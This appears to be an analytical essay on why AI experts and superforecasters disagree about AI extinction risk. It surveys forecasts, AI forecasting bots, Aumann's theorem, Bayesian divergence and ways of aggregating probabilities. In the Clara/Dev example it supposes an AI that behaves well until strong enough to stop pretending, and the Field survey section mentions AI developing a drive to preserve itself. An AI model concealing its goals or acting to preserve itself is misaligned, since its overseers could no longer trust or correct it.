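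The panel's experts have continued to underestimate AI on some tests. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader objected that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had already solved three between them, so the advance in AI capability was smaller than the scores suggest. A result from one benchmark this small is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the larger misses in the 2022 tournament.

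The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel revised its expectations in spring 2026. Participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 participants who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This cut the gap between the groups by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, so the shift was modest.

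Superforecasters no longer clearly expect slower progress than experts do. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both groups also forecast METR's measure of the longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the two medians were 3.5 and 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

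Forecasts of what the panel will say are easy to misread. In an earlier question, participants estimated what share of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the institute had presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose that description and still be almost sure that progress would be slow. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. For the question about artificial general intelligence, participants do give a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of panelists will hold a particular opinion.

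### Have estimates of catastrophe changed too?

As of October 2026, no published survey appears to have asked the 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters again about extinction by 2100. The institute's brief follow-up in May 2023 reached only a few of them. It is therefore unknown whether superforecasters who now expect faster AI progress have also become more worried about extinction.

The nearest substitute is a LEAP survey from May and June 2026, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises. It asked participants about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, assuming either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The summary gives the median answers for experts only.

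| Catastrophe from AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In 2022, the median expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size from AI by 2100, without assuming any particular rate of AI progress. The 2026 experts gave a lower chance even assuming rapid progress, so there is no sign here that faster AI has made experts more worried. However, the 2026 panel consists of different people, which could explain the lower numbers.

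Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a disaster smaller than extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts. This does not show that they have changed their minds about extinction, since the sceptics in the 2023 project also expected considerable harm from AI while thinking extinction very unlikely.

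A separate series of surveys of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts, does show a rise. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the latest survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in responses can make the median jump. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median would have been lower if only slightly fewer had. Only about 10% of the researchers invited responded, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because their employers publish less at the conferences the survey drew on. The survey also included no superforecasters, so it cannot show whether the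 gap between the groups has changed.

### AI forecasters as neutral judges

Ann and Ben might both accept the verdict of a forecaster who belonged to neither side and had an excellent record. That forecaster could be an AI system, usually a language model with added software that guides it through searching for evidence, weighing it and settling on a probability.

AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows professional forecasters ahead of bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though in one quarter the lead was not statistically significant. By July 2026, Scott Alexander thought the best people and the best bots were too close to tell apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he reports that people took the first two places in a recent Metaculus tournament of about 50 questions, and a bot from Preseen came third. Preseen's bot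 also beat every human in a tournament on financial markets. In a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

Some earlier claims of parity deserve less trust. Researchers often test models on questions that already have answers, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about those answers can leak into the test. ForecastBench avoids this by asking about events that have not happened yet. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced it, emphasises that its large, regularly updated question set allows precise comparisons between models and people. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions have answers so far, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters,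 so it has an interest in the comparison, but long-range questions will be the last to get answers.

Alexander tried two AI forecasters on a longer-range question, whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States will halve by 2040. They gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The systems agree closely, but they may have used many of the same sources, and nobody will know how accurate the forecasts were until 2040.

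Alexander then asked about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is working for. The systems' forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He rejected them because he thought the question was too unlike those the systems had forecast accurately, and because AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views. Ann or Ben could make the same objection to any forecast about extinction, and there is no track record yet that would answer it.

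AI forecasters have also been weak at conditional forecasts, which the search for cruxes depends on. About a year before Alexander's later post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the newest systems had improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems estimate the chance of various AI disasters. They put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

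The AI-specific figures roughly match those of the LEAP experts. The systems may have reached them by independent reasoning, or they may have absorbed human experts' published estimates from their training data and web searches. If they absorbed the estimates, they are repeating one side's opinion rather than judging it. Researchers could withhold published estimates from some systems and check whether their forecasts change.

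The project also covers smaller losses, such as a thousand deaths, which could happen soon enough for forecasts of them to be scored. Harford suggests that we might learn something about the larger risks from these. How much we can learn is disputed, since the 2023 sceptics said that even two escalating AI disasters would leave their median estimate of existential catastrophe at no more than 1.3%.

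AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that these probabilities, unlike most other quantitative forecasts, do not come from a validated model or method. One of its two writers advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable, so this is not an objection to forecasting in general. The objection also applies to AI forecasters, because accurate election predictions validate a system's method only for similar questions. An AI system can answer thousands of short-run questions, enough to measure its skill far more precisely than 38 questions measured anyone's in 2022, but all the questions that can be scored soon are about the next few months or years.

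## What does it mean when informed people still disagree?

Ann and Ben can exchange reasons, compare records and look for events that would change their minds, and still hold estimates of 20% and 0.12%. A residual disagreement is a difference that remains after both sides have shared and understood each other's evidence and arguments. A theorem from the 1970s seems to imply that two fully rational people could never have one.

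### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the probability a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The proof also assumes that both people reason without error.

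Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Ann and Ben consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out the other's result. Both now know that the tosses gave one head and one tail, so both move to 1/2.

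Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example that can be recast as a card game. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, at random, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Ann says 1/2, and Ben, who has ruled out the 4, says 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's number before hearing it. Aumann's theorem does not apply because Ben isn't sure that Ann knows his number. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, and then she couldn't tell whether his probability was 1/3 or 1.

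Ann and Ben can reach agreement by telling each other only their probabilities. Ann says 1/2, but Ben learns nothing from this because she would say it whatever the card was. Ben says 1/3, and Ann repeats 1/2. Ben can now rule out the 3, because if that had been the card, Ann would have ruled out the 4 when he said 1/3 and dropped to zero. He moves to 1/2, the same as Ann.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people who take turns stating their probabilities for an event, each updating on what the other says, will eventually agree if they start from the same prior and there are only finitely many things each might have learned. But for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last round, when they suddenly agree.

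People who agree in this way may still know less than if they had shared their evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin in private and want to know whether the two coins match. Both will put the probability at 1/2 however many times they exchange estimates, although they could settle the question by showing each other the coins.

These results make it hard to show from a record of a debate that anyone was irrational. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that two perfectly rational people taking turns to state probabilities could produce any finite sequence, provided that whenever one claims certainty, the other agrees at once. In one of their examples, the two people say 1/4 four times between them and then jump to 3/4. The stalemates of 2022 and 2023 therefore don't prove by themselves that any participant was irrational. But this is a rather weak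 defence of the participants, because these constructions rely on carefully arranged private information, while most arguments about AI risk are public.

### Which assumptions fail

In an essay quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". If Ben shared Ann's prior and trusted her reasoning, he could infer from her 20% estimate that she had evidence he lacked, and he would have no reason to favour his own evidence merely because it was his. But all three of Aumann's assumptions are doubtful in disputes about extinction.

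The weakest assumption is the common prior. Aumann cites the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Even if Harsanyi was right, no two people have received the same information all their lives, and people have not agreed on a method for choosing a prior for human extinction. Someone who starts from the fact that most species have gone extinct will choose a much higher prior than someone who starts from how long humans have survived.

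People with different priors can still disagree after any amount of frank discussion. Suppose Ann's 20% and Ben's 0.12% come entirely from their priors. They then learn of evidence that both consider ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Ann moves to 71% and Ben to 1.2%, but her odds are still 208 times his.

Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. Ann and Ben can read each other's numbers, but they must also trust that the numbers are sincere and know that this trust is mutual. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that groups can easily make everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge, and they find the assumption of identical priors problematic too. They add that people often still disagree after hearing and discussing all the obviously relevant facts.

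Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. He thought this might be evidence against common priors, but they might instead doubt that others reason ideally and suspect them of systematic biases. If Ann believes that Ben disregards unpleasant news, she can infer much less from his 0.12% about the evidence he has seen. Her suspicion is enough to prevent agreement even if it is mistaken.

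If Ann and Ben have shared all their evidence, the theorem implies that their disagreement comes from different starting points, distrust or mistakes. It does not show that either of them is irrational.

### The same quiet decade, read in two ways

If everyone knows how probable each observation would be under each hypothesis, enough shared evidence will bring almost any two people with different priors close to agreement, provided neither has ruled out the truth. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) show in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that when people are even slightly unsure of these probabilities, they may remain far apart even after seeing unlimited evidence.

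Suppose Clara and Dev each see a 20% chance that AI much more capable than people would turn against humanity. Clara expects dangerous AI to cause serious accidents early on, while Dev expects it to behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. They then see the same events over the next decade.

| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a quiet decade if AI is dangerous | 20% | 90% |
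| Chance of a quiet decade if AI is safe | 90% | 90% |
| Estimate of the danger beforehand | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate after a quiet decade | 5.3% | 20% |
| Estimate after a decade with a serious accident | 67% | 20% |

Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet a quiet decade turns their agreement into an almost fourfold gap. It reassures Clara and tells Dev nothing.

The last row is a check on each of them. Because Clara finds a quiet decade reassuring, she has to find an accident alarming. If she dismissed accidents as irrelevant, she would be fitting the evidence to her conclusion. Dev is consistent, but no decade can count against his view, so he needs some other kind of evidence, such as a way to inspect an AI system's goals directly.

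Clara and Dev can keep disagreeing even if neither is certain how to read the evidence. Suppose Clara gives her own reading a 90% chance and Dev's a 10% chance, while Dev does the reverse. After a very long run in which nine decades in ten are quiet, both can rule out dangerous AI that causes accidents early. They can't rule out dangerous AI that gives no warning, because it would produce the same record as safe AI. Clara ends up at 2.4% and Dev at 18%, and more decades like these will never bring them closer, although they agree that nine in ten future decades will be quiet. In the same way, the opponents of 2023 could make similar forecasts for 2030 and still disagree about what the forecasted events would mean for the rest of the century.

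Real disputes have this structure too. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) mentions experts who had the same data but disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Those who believed it did presumably thought inspectors' contrary reports were biased. Extra evidence can also undermine earlier evidence. In the 2016 paper's example, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites might take it as proof of a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere in the country, they should start to suspect the detector.

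In the 2016 paper's most surprising result, two people who are almost sure how to read the evidence can each be nearly certain that they will eventually learn the truth and that the other won't. Whether they end up agreeing depends on how much probability they leave for evidence far from what they expect. They will eventually agree if that probability falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution, but may not if it falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Their beliefs can even stay close for a long time before diverging.

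### Six explanations for the remaining gap

These models show that rational people could disagree indefinitely, but not that the real people Ann and Ben represent disagree for rational reasons. There are six plausible explanations for the real disagreement, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Different priors | Shared evidence moves both sides equally in log-odds, and the same people also differ about other dangers | In 2022, people with high estimates for AI tended to have high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons |
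| Different trust in arguments with many steps | The same people take opposite sides over long theoretical arguments on unrelated subjects | The 2023 groups differed in this way about AI, but the study did not test other subjects |
| Deference to one's own circle | People change their estimates when respected colleagues do | In 2023, each group's best crux was whether its own peers would change their minds |
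| Motivated reasoning | People examine unwelcome evidence more harshly, and rewards for accuracy narrow the gap | Some patterns in the 2022 forecasts fit a search for confirmation, but they have other plausible explanations |
| Selection of who becomes an expert | People are worried before they become experts | Surveys taken at one moment cannot show which came first |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Sceptics become more worried as they learn the arguments | Newcomers at the Harvard talk did, but most of the sceptics in 2023 did not |

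Of the possible explanations for disagreement, unfamiliarity with key ideas has been tested most directly. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others saw future AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself. Only 21% were well or fairly well acquainted with instrumental convergence, an idea the concerned group of 2023 relied on, and 63% had at most heard of it.

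People who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it. But knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

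People may also study AI safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by studying it. To test whether arguments change minds, Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. People became slightly more worried after reading, but the data could not establish an effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A short passage is also a weak substitute for months of study. The 2023 sceptics are better evidence that unfamiliarity does not fully explain the disagreement, because they studied the subject at length and hardly changed their views.

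Selection could produce a very large gap without anyone learning anything. Suppose that among 1,000 graduates, 100 put the risk from AI at 10% and 900 put it at 0.1%. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second become AI safety researchers, AI safety will have 20 worried researchers and 9 unworried ones. Their median estimate will be 10%, a hundred times the median among all graduates. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since people who think AI is dangerous may avoid jobs building it. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers in Field's survey averaged 1.6 and people in industry averaged 3.6. But the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

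An explanation specific to AI, such as superforecasters thinking of AI as a tool, can't account for all of the disagreement, because similar gaps appear in forecasts about biotechnology. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used the 2022 tournament's forecasts to study the dangers of advanced biotechnology. The experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 4%. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts of the annual risk of extinction were 140 times the superforecasters'. Different priors about how fragile civilisation is would explain gaps in both subjects, as would worried people being more likely to study catastrophe.

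Differences in values seem to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into its premises, compared optimists with pessimists, and looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled their other differences. The table shows the average results for the debate on existential risk.

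| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. In one comparison, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. They differ mainly over whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, about a third of the disagreements in the debate about AI companions are over what is desirable.

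This makes a clash of values an unlikely explanation of the gap, and it fits the idea that people interpret the same evidence using different causal models. But the method has clear limits. The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for about three-quarters of the conclusions. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but it is harder to check how the models sorted disagreements into types. People may also hold their views for reasons other than the ones they give on a podcast. For example, someone who adopted an opinion from friends would probably still defend it with causal arguments.

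No single explanation accounts for all of the disagreement. Unfamiliarity with the subject probably matters for newcomers, but it cannot explain why well-read opponents differ. Priors and selection into the field are better explanations because they could produce gaps of this size about both AI and pathogens. Researchers could test the role of selection by paying randomly chosen people from unrelated fields to study a risk for a year. If the participants' views ended up close to the experts', knowledge would explain more of the gap than selection does.

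### Should Ann and Ben move towards each other?

Ann and Ben have to decide how to respond to their disagreement, whatever caused it. Acemoglu and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that nobody changes their view merely because someone else disagrees. Philosophers have studied the problem mostly through disagreements between "epistemic peers", people who are equally well informed and equally likely to judge the evidence correctly.

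David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Because the friends have been equally reliable, Christensen takes the conciliatory view that each should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. He adds that neither may dismiss the other simply by citing their own disputed calculation, since that would assume the calculation is correct.

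*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) gives a more general rule. When Ann finds that Ben disagrees, she should give herself the same chance of being right as she would have if she had imagined this kind of disagreement beforehand. Suppose each would have given themselves a 60% chance. If "being right" means having the probability that the evidence supports, Ann should move from 20% to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 0.12%, or about 12%, and Ben should move from 0.12% to about 8%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 167 to about 1.5, even though each still trusts their own judgement more.

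By the same calculation, Ben can stay below 0.2% only if he gives Ann less than a 0.4% chance of having read the evidence correctly. That requires a lot of confidence in his own judgement on a question without precedent. But the rule also gives great influence to anyone who names a high number. If Ben gives a 1% chance of being right to a stranger who says 90%, his estimate rises from 0.12% to 1%. If Ann gave the same chance to a stranger with a very low number, her estimate would fall by a much smaller proportion.

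Thomas Kelly defends a more steadfast view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), arguing that what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on who disagrees. Suppose the evidence supports 0.12%, and Ben has judged it correctly while Ann has made a mistake. If both give the two opinions equal weight, Ben has to abandon a sound judgement because Ann reasoned badly. If both have misjudged the evidence, splitting the difference does not make the result reasonable.

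The obvious objection to Kelly is that Ann and Ben feel equally sure that they judged correctly. Telling people to hold firm if they are right gives them little guidance when they can't tell whether they are. Conciliatory views also face a problem, because philosophers disagree about conciliation itself. If its supporters gave equal weight to their critics, they would have to become less confident that people should do so.

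Elga also limits his own rule. Two friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too. Each therefore thought beforehand that the other was less likely to be right, so neither has to change their mind much. The same could be true of Ann and Ben if they disagree about how far to trust theoretical arguments and which history is relevant. But they would then agree on little that they could use to judge each other. Each could dismiss the other only by relying on the views in dispute, which Christensen forbids.

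The restaurant example is a poor model for existential risk because the friends know each other's record on the same kind of sum, whereas Ann and Ben have no such record for extinction. It is therefore hard to show whether they are peers. Some movement toward the other side's estimate still seems right, especially for anyone whose own estimate depends on near-certainty that well-informed opponents are wrong. Simply counting the people on each side would be a mistake, because twenty people who took their estimate from the same essay add little to what its writer said.

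People can also defer to others in their actions without changing their beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues consider cases in which any member of a group can act alone, for example by publishing a dangerous discovery. If each acts on their own judgment, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. In their model, if an action's harm equals one standard deviation of the members' errors in estimating its value, there is about a 50% chance that someone in a group of four wrongly takes it. They recommend that members become more reluctant to act alone. Ben could follow this advice and still believe that the risk is 0.12%.

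### Two ways to combine 20% and 0.12%

An onlooker who can't choose between Ann and Ben may want a single number. Averaging their probabilities gives about 10%. Averaging their log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, gives odds of √(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

The choice of method therefore changes the answer almost sixfold. The table shows how each method's answer changes when Ben lowers his estimate, and when new evidence arrives that both people consider ten times as probable if extinction is coming as if it is not.

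| | Average of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ann at 20%, Ben at 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Ann at 20%, Ben at 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.54% |
| Combine the original pair, then apply the new evidence | 52.8% | 14.8% |
| Apply the new evidence to each person, then combine | 36.3% | 14.8% |

With the geometric mean, the onlooker can combine the opinions before or after the evidence arrives and get the same result. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. The order does matter with the simple average, because Ann predicted the new evidence better and should get more weight, which a fixed average doesn't give her.

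However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to small numbers. When Ben divides his estimate by ten, the combined figure falls by about two-thirds, although hardly anyone can reliably tell 0.12% from 0.012%. The simple average has the opposite fault, since it barely changes with Ben's estimate once that is well below Ann's. The average is right if the onlooker thinks exactly one of them has read the evidence correctly but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if both have made proportionate errors around a reasonable figure.

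Neither method suits people who have independent evidence. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) considers two hypothetical experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent and neither admits any ignorance, Bayes' theorem combines their estimates into 4.2%, which is lower than either. The calculation starts from even odds, so each estimate below 50% counts as a new reason to doubt the catastrophe. Most people who estimate existential risk have read many of the same arguments, so treating their estimates as independent would count those arguments repeatedly. Lohn prefers a method based on geometric means for assessments of shared evidence.

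### Are these probabilities worth using at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, would reject both 10% and 1.7% because neither comes from a validated method. They would accept a probability based on past frequencies, like those insurers use, or on a tested theory, like those behind asteroid forecasts. Combining two unfounded numbers cannot produce a well-founded one, so they think governments should favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risks.

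Writing down a number can help people notice mistakes they missed when reasoning in words alone, as it did for the 2023 sceptic who multiplied his forecast by ten. But removing a contradiction makes beliefs consistent, not necessarily accurate.

Another option is to use a range. Philosophers who defend imprecise probabilities think that when evidence is poor, a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.12% to 20%, represents a person's belief better than a single number does. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk and cost a ten-thousandth of what extinction would destroy. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.02%, which holds for the whole range. If the measure cost a hundredth of that loss, the threshold would be 2%, and the range would not settle whether to adopt it. The ends of the range are also no better founded than the opinions they came from.

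Lohn proposes to separate ignorance from randomness. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you have evidence for only one star, so what Lohn calls your "belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from the three sides you haven't seen.

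Lohn applies this to the 2023 project's initial medians, 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned group. Each group divides its confidence among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn recovers a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against.

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
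|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned group | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

On these figures, the groups would agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, so Lohn chose them to show that this is mathematically possible. The participants' arguments suggest that they also differed about the evidence for catastrophe.

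The method has its own problems. Lohn accepts that different rules for combining such assessments can give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. Converting the assessments back to a probability also relies on a convention. If a decision-maker split each group's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the sceptics would be at 25% and the concerned group at 50%, far above what either group said. The simplest part of the proposal, asking people separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, is probably the most useful.

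Sometimes no policy is attractive across the whole range of estimates. Clancy asks whether society should speed up science, which would improve health and raise incomes but might also bring forward engineered pandemics. Using the tournament's forecasts, he finds that the benefits would outweigh the costs if there were no risk to civilisation itself. Once he includes extinction, the answer depends on whose forecasts he uses. With the experts' forecasts, speeding up science is a bad choice in one version of his model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. A funder who refuses to use either set of forecasts still has to decide whether to pay for faster science, and either choice will suit one set better than the other.

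## What would count as resolving the disagreement?

Clancy's funder has to act whether or not the experts and superforecasters agree, so a decision both sides could accept might count as resolution. A scientist would probably ask for more, for instance that the evidence lead both sides to the same probability. Ann and Ben could meet one of these standards without meeting the other. If researchers choose a standard only after seeing their results, they can call almost any debate a success.

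### How much did the gap narrow?

The obvious criterion is that people's probabilities converge. This suits a case like Aumann's coin, where each person has seen one toss and their estimates converge because they have pooled what they saw. Researchers still have to decide how to measure convergence.

In 2023, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap between them shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Other reasonable measures give different results. The table applies four measures to the medians and means that Rosenberg and colleagues published.

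| Measure of the gap | Narrowing between medians | Narrowing between means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 20% | 16% |
| One estimate divided by the other | 33% | 2% |
| Difference in log-odds | 8% | 2% |
| Percentage points multiplied by log-odds | 27% | 18% |

(The last row is the measure of disagreement that underlies the value of discrimination.) Depending on the measure used, an enthusiast could correctly report that eight weeks of argument closed a third of the gap and a critic that it closed 2%.

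Percentage points also understate changes of mind among sceptics. As the question about copying, resources and shutdown showed, a tenfold rise in their median would barely narrow the gap in percentage points but would cut it by about 40% in log-odds. A drop in the concerned group's median from 25% to 15% would cut the gap by 40% in percentage points but 11% in log-odds. Log-odds seem better for judging how far evidence moved people, because evidence of a given strength shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Percentage points are more useful for decisions, since expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability.

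Even identical forecasts can mislead, because the forecasters may differ in how much they think they know. In Lohn's terms, one person at 25% might claim no ignorance, while another might be 99.6% ignorant. One new finding should barely move the first person's estimate but could move the second's a long way, so their agreement might not last.

### Agreement without learning

People can converge simply because they see each other's answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, five times each. For two questions they learned nothing about other people's answers, for two they saw their group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's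 answers. The experimenters paid students for accuracy, and nobody could gain by agreeing with the others.

When the students could see other answers, their own moved much closer together, while the answers in the control condition hardly changed. The groups' collective error did not fall significantly, but the students became more confident, and the truth tended to lie near the edge of the narrower range of answers.

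These students herded even though they answered privately and were paid for accuracy, so those precautions are not enough to prevent herding. But the students exchanged only numbers, while Ann and Ben can ask each other for reasons. Some of the numbers were also poor guides. For population density, the arithmetic mean of all first answers was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184.

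Later experiments have found conditions in which sharing estimates helps. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) had people connected in different networks estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones, where a few people have more influence than the rest.

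But the result depends on what people believed at the start. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Equal influence worked better when first answers were spread fairly evenly around their centre. When a few answers were far above the rest, groups did better if some members had more influence, because extreme answers otherwise dominated the average. Estimates of extinction risk are similarly lopsided, with many near zero and a few very high. Still, these experiments don't show that a few people should dominate a debate about extinction. They used questions with known answers, and unequal influence helped by reducing the effect of outliers that were badly wrong, whereas nobody knows whether the outliers are wrong about AI.

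If a crowd shares a bias, social influence can make its answers cluster more tightly around the wrong value. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes this danger and proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve the group's estimate. Someone who doesn't change their answer may be stubborn or may know something the others don't, so a study that treats every unmoved participant as a failure would penalise informed people along with stubborn ones.

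### Why accuracy needs the right comparison

Greater accuracy seems a safer criterion than convergence, but it works only if forecasts can be scored in time. Once the outcomes were known, researchers could confirm that discussion had improved forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. No one can score forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time. Even when outcomes are known, accuracy can mislead if researchers compare each person's later forecasts with that person's earlier ones.

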